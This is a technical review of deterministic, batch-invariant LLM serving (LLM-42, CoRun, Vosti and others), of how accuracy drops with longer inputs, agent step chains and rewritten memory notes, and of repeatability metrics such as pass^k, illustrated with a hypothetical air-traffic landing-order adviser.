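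Attention lets the model draw on earlier text by combining intermediate results that the server caches for every earlier token. One core would take too long to do this for a long text, so the kernel splits the work across several. An ordinary kernel chooses the number of pieces based on the load, and might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel uses a fixed piece size instead. It always divides those 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so it groups the additions the same way at any load.

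The cache can also change how a kernel groups tokens. Suppose a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Processing the two groups separately takes three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, while processing all 128 together takes four. Thinking Machines Lab solved this problem by writing the new tokens into the cache before attention begins.

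Two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes built on these ideas. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes another way one request can affect another. Servers cut long prompts into chunks. If two prompts have 6,000 tokens each and a chunk holds 8,192, the first prompt leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of the first determines where the server cuts the second. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens. It also ties random choices to a seed for each request, so answers can repeat even at temperatures above zero. In 50 trials, one group of prompts produced up to 18 different outputs in the ordinary mode and one in the deterministic mode.

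All this slows the server down, and estimates of how much vary widely. Thinking Machines Lab timed a separate job, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with a smaller model. The job took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the delay per token on larger models spread over several GPUs. The table converts these and other results to a common scale.

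| Measured by | Software | Time needed, as a multiple of the ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Modified vLLM | 1.6 |
| LMSYS | SGLang | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, large jobs | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM | Up to 3.8 |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM and SGLang | 1.7 to 10.3 per token |

The models, hardware and workloads differ, so the rows are not a ranking of the programs. They do show that no single figure describes how much determinism slows inference. Because of the slowdown, LMSYS recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

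Much of that slowdown may be avoidable. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant when used on their own. Results vary because the software that chooses between these kernels bases its choice partly on the batch. Existing modes prevent this by always using one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent still allows a choice of kernels, but holds constant the few batch-dependent values that affect it. After tuning for each load, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary mode.

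### Checking the answer afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't need repeatable answers. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, 11 ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to switch the whole batch to slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens a second.

Their alternative, LLM-42, writes quickly first and checks afterwards. It relies on the fact that most kernels add in a fixed order for a fixed amount of work. A check that always covers the same number of tokens will therefore always round in the same way. For a request that needs a repeatable answer, the procedure is as follows:

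1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it with other prompts and produces a first token, which is therefore repeatable.
2. It writes the next few tokens at full speed in whatever batch is available, and holds them back from the user.
3. It runs those tokens through the model again in a check of fixed size, padding the check with dummy tokens if there are too few.
4. It releases the tokens up to the first disagreement, adds the check's own choice for the next one, and discards the rest.
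5. It replaces the cached results from the fast pass with those from the check, then carries on writing.

Suppose the fast pass writes three tokens and only the first matches the check. The server keeps that token, replaces the second with the check's token and discards the third. Step 5 matters even if every token matches, because slightly different numbers left in the cache could change a later token. Each check yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck.

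With one deterministic request among 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, close to the full speed of 931. The server redid about 7% of its work when it checked 32 tokens at a time and 46% when it checked 256, because one early disagreement means redoing every token after it. But short checks use the GPU inefficiently, so LLM-42 combines short stretches from several requests into one check.

With LLM-42, the answer no longer depends on load, but the number of discarded tokens and the response time still do. This is a drawback for a system with deadlines, and LLM-42's throughput does not reflect it. Engineers could calculate a worst-case time by assuming that every check confirms only one token, but it would be far longer than the usual time.

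### Filling the empty places

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, also relies on kernels adding in a fixed order for a fixed amount of work, but it makes every batch the same size from the start. It processes each prompt alone, then writes the answers in batches that always have 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy requests. A request may move from one place to another as its neighbours finish, but for most kernels this doesn't affect the result. To handle the exceptions, Zhao and colleagues stopped attention from splitting its sums during writing and fixed the order in which several GPUs combine their results.

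Aerospace engineers will recognise this approach from partitions with reserved time slots. Both always allow for the worst case, so that a neighbour's activity makes no difference.

On a busy server, CoRun is slower than the ordinary mode but much faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. For one writing step with 32 requests, the ordinary mode took 19.4 milliseconds, CoRun 32.6 and the batch-invariant mode 88.4. Over three large models and six workloads, CoRun produced 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant mode. With only one request running, however, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places. Processing prompts one at a time also makes short requests wait behind long ones.

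Zhao and colleagues tested repeatability on 32 prompts per model, running each alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared at most eight tokens of each answer. The test required both the chosen tokens and their probabilities to match exactly. Rounding differences show up in the probabilities long before a word changes. Comparing only words would have been a weak test, since the Feynman answers agreed for 102 tokens.

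The two research groups disagree about LLM-42's speed when every request needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their large jobs. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. They compared it with different software and ran up to 256 requests at once, which made checks very frequent. LLM-42 also discarded 18% of tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model and 45% on a model that sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a tiny rounding difference in the second model can send a token to a different sub-network, which does a different calculation.

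The choice therefore depends mostly on the traffic. LLM-42 suits a shared server where few requests need repeatable answers, and CoRun suits large jobs where every request does. Neither is an obvious fit for a safety-related adviser with light traffic and firm deadlines. Running that adviser on its own computer with a small fixed batch may be enough.

### Why a deterministic mode can work on one model and fail on another

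Batch size is only one of the things a server varies. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang in four ways, using two models, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B:

- **Batching.** They ran each prompt alone and then in batches of two, four and eight, in different orders.
- **Prompt chunking.** They processed each prompt whole and then in chunks of between 64 and 1,024 tokens.
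- **Generation path.** They let the model write 128 tokens, then gave the same tokens back to it as part of a prompt. A server handles text it is reading and text it is writing with different code, but the scores should be the same.
- **Cache reuse.** They ran a prompt from scratch and then again after an earlier request had left the same opening in the cache.

On a production server, all four can vary without the user's knowledge. The server may split a prompt into different chunks because other prompts are waiting. It may have the beginning of a prompt cached in the morning but need to recompute it in the afternoon because newer requests have replaced it in the cache. A decision can then depend on which requests came before it as well as on current load.

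The researchers compared all the scores for the next token and counted a match only if every bit agreed. On Llama, both versions of vLLM's batch-invariant mode and one version of SGLang's deterministic mode matched in every comparison. The other SGLang version, which uses attention kernels written in the Triton language, passed the batching and chunking tests but matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generation paths. On Gemma, all of these modes failed all four tests. The table gives the Gemma match counts, including those for Vosti, the researchers' own system.

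| Mode and attention kernel | Batching (of 296) | Chunking (of 90) | Generation path (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
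| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Gemma's design is part of the explanation. Some of its layers attend only to a window of recent text, while Llama's attend to all of it. The FlashAttention 3 kernel uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether to apply the window, which also changes how it divides the sums. One long request can therefore change the arithmetic for a short request in the same batch. This can't happen on Llama because it has no windows.

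SGLang's Triton version failed the generation-path test on both models because it uses different methods for reading and writing. In vLLM's Triton version, how the server splits a prompt affects which blocks of irrelevant text the kernel skips. Processing one of those blocks should have no effect, but it can reset a running maximum and so change later rounding. Qin and colleagues traced only some of the mismatches, so there may be other causes.

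These counts make the modes look worse than they would in use, because a one-bit mismatch seldom changes a word. The modes also usually produced fewer mismatches than the ordinary settings. Their developers had promised less than the tests required. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, describes the feature as a beta version and lists the models on which the developers have validated it. The list includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. For one listed model that also uses windows, the documentation notes that the developers left out the comparison of reading and writing.

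A buyer who saw the Llama results and chose Gemma could not have known from the mode's name that Gemma would behave differently. Whether the mode keeps answers independent of server load depends on the combination of model, kernels and server software, so a change to any of them calls for new tests.

### From tests to a proof

Even a full set of matches covers only the cases that somebody tried. Qin and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every possible schedule, which first required a precise definition. They fix a configuration, which includes the model, the number formats, the hardware and the software. They then take any two runs, T₁ and T₂, and a request in each, r₁ and r₂, with the same prompt and the same starting state for random choices. The system is deterministic if, in every such case,

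view(r₁, T₁) ≤ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≤ view(r₁, T₁)

Here the view of a request is the sequence of scores and tokens it has received so far, and ≤ means "is the beginning of", so the two answers must agree bit for bit up to the length of the shorter one. The definition ignores everything else in the run, including how the server grouped the requests and how long each one took. It doesn't require an answer to arrive at all, so it doesn't guarantee that deadlines are met.

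Vosti is a server built to meet this definition, and its proof has two parts. The first covers the software that schedules requests and manages the cache. Its central claim is that every stored result equals what the model would calculate from scratch for the same text. The proof shows that each step preserves this equality, whatever the server groups, reuses or deletes, so each set of scores depends only on the request's own text. The second part shows that the kernels apply the same operations in the same order to a given token, however many other tokens are processed with it.

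To make the proof possible, Vosti chooses its kernels when it starts and runs only configurations that the proof covers. It also compares the actual text before reusing a cached result, because servers find cached text by short codes, and different texts can occasionally have the same code. The scheduling and model software has about 14,000 lines. Its proof has about 65,000 lines, and a computer checks it in under a minute.

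The proof relies on the unproven assumptions that the compiler and the GPU behave as described, that the two parts fit together correctly, and that no calculation in the attention kernel produces an infinite or undefined value. Qin and colleagues therefore also tested Vosti, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. In a simulated series of long conversations, it finished 1.14 to 2.20 times faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. It runs on only one GPU, so it can't run the largest models.

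### One configuration, and possibly one wrong answer

All these guarantees apply to one fixed configuration. A newer GPU may add numbers in a different order or round differently inside its matrix circuits, so a spare server with a different GPU can give a different answer from the main one. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in the model's largest calculations and avoided the circuits that differ. Those calculations then matched exactly on three generations of Nvidia GPU. In complete runs of three models on four tests, the text still differed on one problem because of an attention kernel they had not fixed.

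Configurations can also change unintentionally. Some software times several kernels when it starts and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated this search on the same GPU, it chose a different kernel for one of nine calculation sizes because two candidates were almost equally fast. A restart could therefore change a server's answers. They also found that one model's standard prompt includes the current date, so runs on either side of midnight gave the model different inputs. In one comparison, this changed the text on up to 38% of problems where it would otherwise have matched. Replaying a decision requires saving the user's request, the full text that reached the model, and the kernels that processed it.

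Repeatable output can still be wrong every time. As an extreme case, Qin and colleagues describe a useless server that satisfies their definition by giving every token a score of zero and always picking the same one.

Fixed arithmetic can also hide a close decision. Suppose the adviser's model rates two landing orders almost equally. On an ordinary server, it might recommend one of them 992 times in 1,000 and the other eight times, and an engineer could see from the split that the choice was close. With batch-invariant kernels, it would recommend the same order every time, and the controller might wrongly conclude that the model strongly preferred that order. An engineer could still see the near-tie in the model's scores, but only if the system recorded them.

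## How answers change with longer inputs and longer runs of decisions

Deterministic server modes make a language model give the same answer to exactly the same input, but the landing-order adviser rarely receives the same input twice. By evening, its description of the traffic is longer than in the morning, its notes may cover hundreds of earlier decisions, and different kinds of aircraft are arriving. Each of these changes can affect how well it decides, even if its arithmetic is reproducible bit for bit.

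Research on these effects mostly measures accuracy (how often answers are right), but repeatability depends on agreement (how often two runs give the same answer). Two runs that each get 80 cases out of 100 right could agree on all 100, or on as few as 60 if they fail on different cases. A fall in accuracy on the same questions shows that some answers changed, but answers can also change while accuracy stays steady. The studies below measured accuracy or task success unless noted.

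### Adding text that should not matter

The adviser might have to choose which of two aircraft lands first. The details of both are at the top of its input, the question is at the bottom, and thirty pages of airport notices are in between. The notices are irrelevant, so its answer should be the same with or without them.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested language models on kinds of problems that most models solve well when the text is short: school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, small programming tasks, and adding three numbers from a list of 50. They put the facts first and the question last, with up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate test, they checked whether the models could still find the facts and the question by asking for them word for word. At the longest setting, Llama-3.1-8B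 recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the models could not read it, which left the distance between the facts and the question as the only difference from the short version. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 50 percentage points on the sums and on programming, and about 20 on the other two tasks. A second small model, Mistral, lost between 8 and 34 points. Across the experiments, accuracy dropped by 13.9% to 85%. The researchers link these drops to earlier work that attributes such drops to training, in which models see some distances between words far more often than others.

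Larger commercial models did better in the blank-space test. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and none on the sums, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. The results for Claude are hard to use because the published table gives identical figures for two tasks, which looks like a copying error.

Longer inputs in real work usually contain more documents rather than blank space. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated sets of documents from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance. Among 26 open-weight models, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points as inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The falls ranged from 3.2 to 28.3 points, though one very weak model improved slightly.

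Eleven of the models were also tested at 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.6 scored 93% at 32,000 tokens and 86% at 128,000, but 38% at 200,000. Testing only up to 128,000 tokens would have given little warning of this drop. At 200,000 tokens, the model also invented answers to 72% of the questions about things that weren't in the documents.

Part of the decline Roig measured comes from harder questions. Some questions required the model to count or compare across documents, and longer inputs contained more documents. One Qwen model answered 82% of single-document questions correctly at 200,000 tokens, but its accuracy on cross-document questions fell from 93% to 61%. Roig ran every setting eight times but reported average scores, not how often the eight runs agreed. A temperature of zero can be used to seek repeatable answers, but on long inputs it made models most likely to repeat themselves endlessly,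 in the worst case 48 times as often as at a temperature of 1.

Models that choose from a fixed list of answers can also become less accurate as inputs get longer. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Its accuracy on one set of questions was 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for inputs of around 20,000. The long and short groups contained different questions, so the long ones may have been harder. But accuracy also fell on two other tests that the researchers ran at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Jev did worst when the sentence it needed was near the middle of the input.

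### Why some models hold steady

More recent models can seem almost unaffected by input length. *GraphNIAH* (2026) measured accuracy on questions about real-world networks hidden in other text. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 38% to 44% of the questions correctly at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60% over the same range, but the fall was not statistically significant.

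Gemini may still have declined. If each length had 100 questions, for example, chance would produce a gap of 11 points or more about one time in seven. The test also began at 200,000 tokens, so it could not detect losses at shorter lengths. *ATLAS* (2026) scored 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most models lost about the same amount with each doubling of input length up to 128,000 tokens, but beyond that some declined far more than others.

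GPT-5.5 does much worse on Graphwalks, a different test in which the model has to trace a path through a long list of connections. *5 new GPT-5.5 upgrades that no developer should ignore*, from the programming newsletter Coding Beauty, gives its scores as 94.8% for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, 73.7% at 256,000 and 45.4% at a million.

An experiment in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) helps reconcile these results. Arjmandi tested models on questions whose answers depended on a few facts scattered through the text of novels, in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. He then cut each input to a quarter of its length by removing only irrelevant text. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, gained 8 and 10 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each gained less than 2 points, which was not significant, although Opus had room to improve because it had answered only about 73%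 of the questions correctly. The inputs were about as long as those of Du and colleagues, so these small gains suggest that the stronger models have largely overcome the effect of irrelevant text at that length.

On 50 Graphwalks problems of up to 200,000 tokens, removing irrelevant connections raised GPT-5.5's score only from 66% to 70%, again not a significant change. Irrelevant text therefore explains little of the model's difficulty with Graphwalks. The amount of relevant material is a more likely explanation. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept inputs at about 128,000 tokens for most tasks and made the questions harder. Several frontier models did well on the easy versions, but all of them scored much lower on the hard ones.

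Other tests fit this explanation. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), the best models get nearly full marks on a standard test that mostly involves finding facts, but GPT-5.4's performance begins to decline beyond about 40,000 tokens when it has to tally many items. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens and found significant declines in keeping track of a changing situation, even among models with similar recall scores.

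A strong current model can therefore probably find one fact in a long input about as well as in a short one, but it is less reliable when it has to combine many facts. The adviser has to combine facts about every aircraft in the list, because the best landing order depends on all of them.

Shortening the input can help, but only if the software keeps the facts needed to answer. When Arjmandi cut text blindly from the middle, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the novel questions fell from 92% to 31%, because the cuts had usually removed those facts. Du and colleagues had a model copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 36% to 67%.

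Another approach divides a long input among several copies of a model. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), a system built this way showed no steady decline up to 4 million tokens. However, the test used only 14 to 16 questions at each length, and one estimate of 53% had a confidence interval from 27% to 80%.

### Steady averages, changed answers

Average accuracy can hide changes caused by irrelevant text, as it hides those caused by rounding. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. They asked each question 20 times with the nonsense and 20 times without it, and estimated how much the nonsense changed the chance of a correct answer. This comes closer to measuring agreement than the other studies do, but it doesn't show whether two wrong answers were the same.

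Their measure of instability is

I = (1/N) × (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + ... + |Δ_N|)

where N is the number of questions and Δᵢ is the change in the chance of answering question i correctly. The bars remove the sign, so gains and losses can't cancel. Suppose that nonsense lowers the adviser's chance of getting one traffic picture right from 90% to 40%, and raises it from 40% to 90% on another. The average accuracy stays at 65%, but the instability is 50 points. Because random variation between samples also produces small differences, the researchers estimated how much it would contribute and subtracted that.

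GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of the four tests, while its instability ranged from 1.4 to 4.9 points. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, its accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points. The contrast was much larger for Mistral Large 3, whose accuracy on one set of science questions fell by 3 points on average but by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth.

Answers tended to become less stable as the researchers added more nonsense, and letting the model reason for longer reduced the instability somewhat. The affected questions differed between models, so nobody could have identified them from the test alone. Answers were more likely to change, in either direction, when a model's confidence was already low. Rounding errors can similarly change an answer when two options are nearly tied, but here the text causes the change, so batch-invariant kernels would reproduce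 the changed answer.

The number of irrelevant notices in the adviser's input could decide a close case. Its makers could measure this by adding notices that shouldn't matter to recorded traffic pictures and counting how many landing orders change. Comparing accuracy scores before and after would miss most of these changes.

### Long chains of steps

Many systems now use a language model as an agent, which works through a task in steps and uses the result of each step to choose the next. An early mistake can therefore make every later step wrong.

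Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured how often nine models completed artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps. In one task, the model updated several account balances through a series of transactions and then reported one of them. Three of the four tasks came in three versions. In the "natural" version, the model received one instruction per turn and could see the whole history. The "compressed" version also gave one instruction per turn, but the model saw only the recent turns and a short record of the current state. The "padded" version gave all the instructions in one turn and, despite its name, added no filler.

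Success fell in all three versions as the number of steps grew. Each doubling of the steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in the natural version, 0.67 in the padded one and 0.50 in the compressed one. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps drives the decline rather than text length, since shortening the text made the decline steeper.

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. As Mittal acknowledges, compression also removed the model's own earlier working, so the text became shorter and lost useful information at the same time. Blind cutting in Arjmandi's experiment had the same flaw. A clean test would keep the number of steps fixed and add filler, which none of the three versions did. The results do show that long chains fail even when the text is short, and that careless shortening is risky.

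Better methods of shortening a model's history seem to do little harm. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when the software frequently condenses their history. Keeping more of the history can still help slightly. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that could hold a million tokens stayed ahead of one limited to 200,000 throughout 12-hour runs on 42 tasks. The gap was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 at the end.

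Mittal's most dramatic result was on the fourth task, in which the model used a tool to follow a hidden chain from point to point. Seven of the nine models completed every two-step chain, but at 16 steps none succeeded more than a third of the time. The success rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each setting was tried only 15 times. The models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are several generations old, so little can be inferred about current models from the point at which these failed.

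The arithmetic of compounding applies to newer models too. If each step is right with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of getting all H steps right is

r^H

| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Small differences in reliability per step become large ones over a whole task. Duan and colleagues let Jev choose the next action for an agent that handles customer requests, such as changes to airline bookings. The agent completed 66.1% of its tasks, compared with 77.6% when an ordinary language model chose the actions. Both versions took about 13 turns per task. If every turn carried the same risk of failure, those results would correspond to about 97.0% and 98.1% reliability per turn, a difference of about one percentage point.

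### When the steps are not independent

The exact chance of completing a task of H steps is the product of each step's chance of being right, given that all the earlier steps were right. This product simplifies to r^H only when every step has the same chance, r.

Mittal reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and takes this as evidence that the risk of error rises. The drop may not be evidence of that, because agents rarely recovered from a first mistake, and many later steps therefore came from runs that had already gone wrong. Accuracy per step would fall even if the risk of a first mistake never changed.

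Averages across different tasks can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose half of the adviser's tasks are easy, with 99% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 23%. The average is 61%, which would predict about 2% success over eight steps (0.61^8). But the adviser would complete 92% of the easy eight-step tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or about 46% overall. Mittal's projection has a similar mismatch. He gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at eight steps, but the formula r^H gives about 2% for that average. Averaging separate curves for each model and task might explain the 42%, but the paper doesn't say he did this.

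Agents can also catch their mistakes. If a check finds nine out of ten errors and the agent then corrects them, 99% reliability per step becomes 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Rerunning the same step in a fully deterministic system only repeats the mistake, so the agent needs new information or a different method.

Performance also depends on whether a task arrives in one message or several. Philippe Laban's team tested the same tasks both ways. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, splitting them across messages reduced performance by 33% in newer models and 39% in older ones. In Mittal's experiment, models did better with one instruction per turn than with all of them at once. The results may differ because Mittal's models could carry out each instruction as it arrived, whereas a model that receives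 half a question may guess at the rest and then stick to its guess.

Many of the adviser's decisions need not depend on earlier ones. If it works out each landing order afresh from radar data, a mistake at six o'clock has no effect on its answer at seven. With 99.9% reliability on each decision, it would still have about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 decisions, but the mistakes would not build on one another. Mistakes can build up if the adviser starts from its own previous list, for instance to stop the order from switching back and forth. Its makers have to weigh a steadier order against the risk of carrying an error forward.

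### Memories that the system rewrites

Some agents keep written notes between tasks. After each task, the model summarises what it has learned, merges this with its earlier notes and reads the result before the next task. The model's parameters stay frozen, but changes in the notes can change its answers.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 grid puzzles that it could solve without notes. The model wrote lessons from correct solutions to those same puzzles, revising the lessons after each solution. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

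Some of that fall could have been luck, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved. They therefore ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Without notes, the model solved each puzzle at least once in ten attempts and averaged 58.5%. After ten rounds of rewriting, it averaged 38.5% and never solved 13 of the puzzles.

They also let four newer models manage their own notes over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined. The table shows their accuracy.

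| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still did better overall with its notes than without them. But a short trial that ended near the peak would have misled readers about how any of these systems would perform later.

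The researchers identify several ways the notes go wrong. The model may combine lessons from tasks that only look alike, fit its lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples, or drop the condition under which a lesson holds. Suppose the adviser notes that it should leave extra space behind heavy aircraft in calm air, when their turbulence lingers. After several rewrites, the note may just say to leave extra space behind heavy aircraft. The adviser will then consistently add unnecessary delays on windy days.

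The order of events also matters. On a benchmark of household tasks, scores were 17 to 38 points lower with notes built up in small batches than with notes written from the same records in one pass. Two identical advisers that saw the same 200 landings in different orders could therefore end the day with different notes and recommend different sequences for the next traffic picture. Anyone who wants to replay a decision has to save the notes exactly as they stood when the system made it.

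Keeping the original records instead of summaries avoids the rewriting, and in several of the tests it worked about as well as the summaries or better. But the records grow without limit, so long inputs would eventually become a problem again. One compromise is to keep the records outside the model, write lessons from them only occasionally, and have a person check the lessons before the adviser uses them.

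*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes a related feedback loop in which an agent's outputs become part of its later inputs, so that a small habit reinforces itself. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper's figures do not measure it. The best-known figure, a 42% fall in task success, comes from 847 simulated workflows and so reflects the simulation's assumptions. The same applies to the paper's stability index, which unusually includes the consistency of answers to similar inputs.

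### The same model, different traffic

A frozen adviser with no notes can still perform worse as traffic grows, because it receives a different mix of cases. Suppose it is right 98% of the time in ordinary traffic and 80% of the time when storms force aircraft to divert. If 5% of its cases involve storms, its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80% = 97.1%

In a stormy season when that share rises to 30%, the adviser gets 7.4% of cases wrong instead of 2.9%, about two and a half times as many. The adviser itself has not changed, and it would give the same answer as before to every old case.

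Rare cases, like the flight plan that stopped the UK's system in 2023, also come up sooner in heavier traffic. A traffic picture that occurs once in 100,000 decisions turns up about every three years at 100 decisions a day, and about every 100 days at 1,000. Growth can also add kinds of traffic that were missing from the training data, such as delivery drones, and the adviser's past accuracy does not show how it will handle them. Rath suggests that agents get worse as their inputs move further from their training data, but offers only the simulation as support. Aviation authorities expect developers to state the conditions a learned component is designed for and to monitor whether it stays within them.

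The right answer can change even when the cases stay the same. If an airport adopts new spacing rules, a landing order that was correct under the old rules may now be wrong. Machine-learning engineers call this concept drift. A system that doesn't keep learning will give the old answer until someone retrains it or changes its instructions.

A system that keeps learning in service could adjust to the storms, the drones and the new rules by itself, but its answers to old cases could change as its parameters change. It could also lose old skills as it gains new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues distinguish this forgetting from the faults in rewritten notes, which appeared even though the tasks stayed the same and the model's parameters never changed.

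Engineers can tell whether the system or its traffic has changed by periodically rerunning a fixed set of old cases with the same settings and the system's current notes. If the answers are the same but accuracy in service has fallen, the traffic or the right answers have probably changed. If the answers are different, something in the system has changed, whether its parameters, its notes or the software around it. Many developers compromise by freezing the model between releases and retraining it on recent cases for the next one. Each release can then be repeatable, although the same case may get a new answer when the next version enters service.

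## How repeatability is measured and how much testing it takes

An engineer who reruns old cases has to decide what counts as the same answer and how many cases to run. Both choices can considerably affect the result. Two systems with the same average score can differ greatly in how often they repeat their answers, and a test of a thousand cases can easily miss a fault that would occur several times a day in service.

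### Agreement and success

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer to the same case. K runs make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so

agreement = matching pairs / (K(K − 1)/2)

If the landing-order adviser gives one order in four runs out of five and a different order in the fifth, six of the ten pairs of runs match, and the agreement rate is 60%. Testers average this rate over many cases. The measure is easy to use because testers don't need to know the right landing order, but an adviser that makes the same mistake every time still scores 100%.

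A measure called pass^k counts only correct answers. It is the chance that a system succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k

Suppose one adviser has an 80% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Average success | pass^3 | pass^8 | Chance that two runs both succeed or both fail |
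|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 51.2% | 17% | 68% |
| Certain on 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

Engineers can identify the tasks the second adviser always fails and avoid assigning it those tasks, but they can't do this with the first.

The formula has to be applied to each task separately and the results averaged. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that applying it to the overall average success rate generally gives a different number. If a system always succeeds on one task and succeeds 60% of the time on another, its average is 80%, and applying the formula to that average gives a pass^3 of 51.2%. The correct pass^3 is 60.8%, the average of 100% and 21.6%.

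Testers also have to estimate p from a limited number of runs, and simply raising the observed success rate to the power k gives a result that is too high on average. The unbiased method looks at every possible group of k runs and counts the groups in which all the runs succeeded. With c successes in n runs, that share is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Four successes in five runs give 4/10, or 40%, for pass^3, whereas cubing 80% gives 51.2%.

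Comparing pass^k with p^k shows whether failures are concentrated on certain tasks. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), an early test of customer-service agents found that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and in all eight attempts on 25% of the tasks. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on about 2% of them, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

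### The same result by different steps

Two runs can reach the same result in different ways. The adviser might check the wind, fuel states and spacing before it recommends an order in one run, then skip the fuel check in the next and happen to recommend the same order. A test that compared only the recommended orders would miss the difference, which could matter a great deal when an aircraft is short of fuel.

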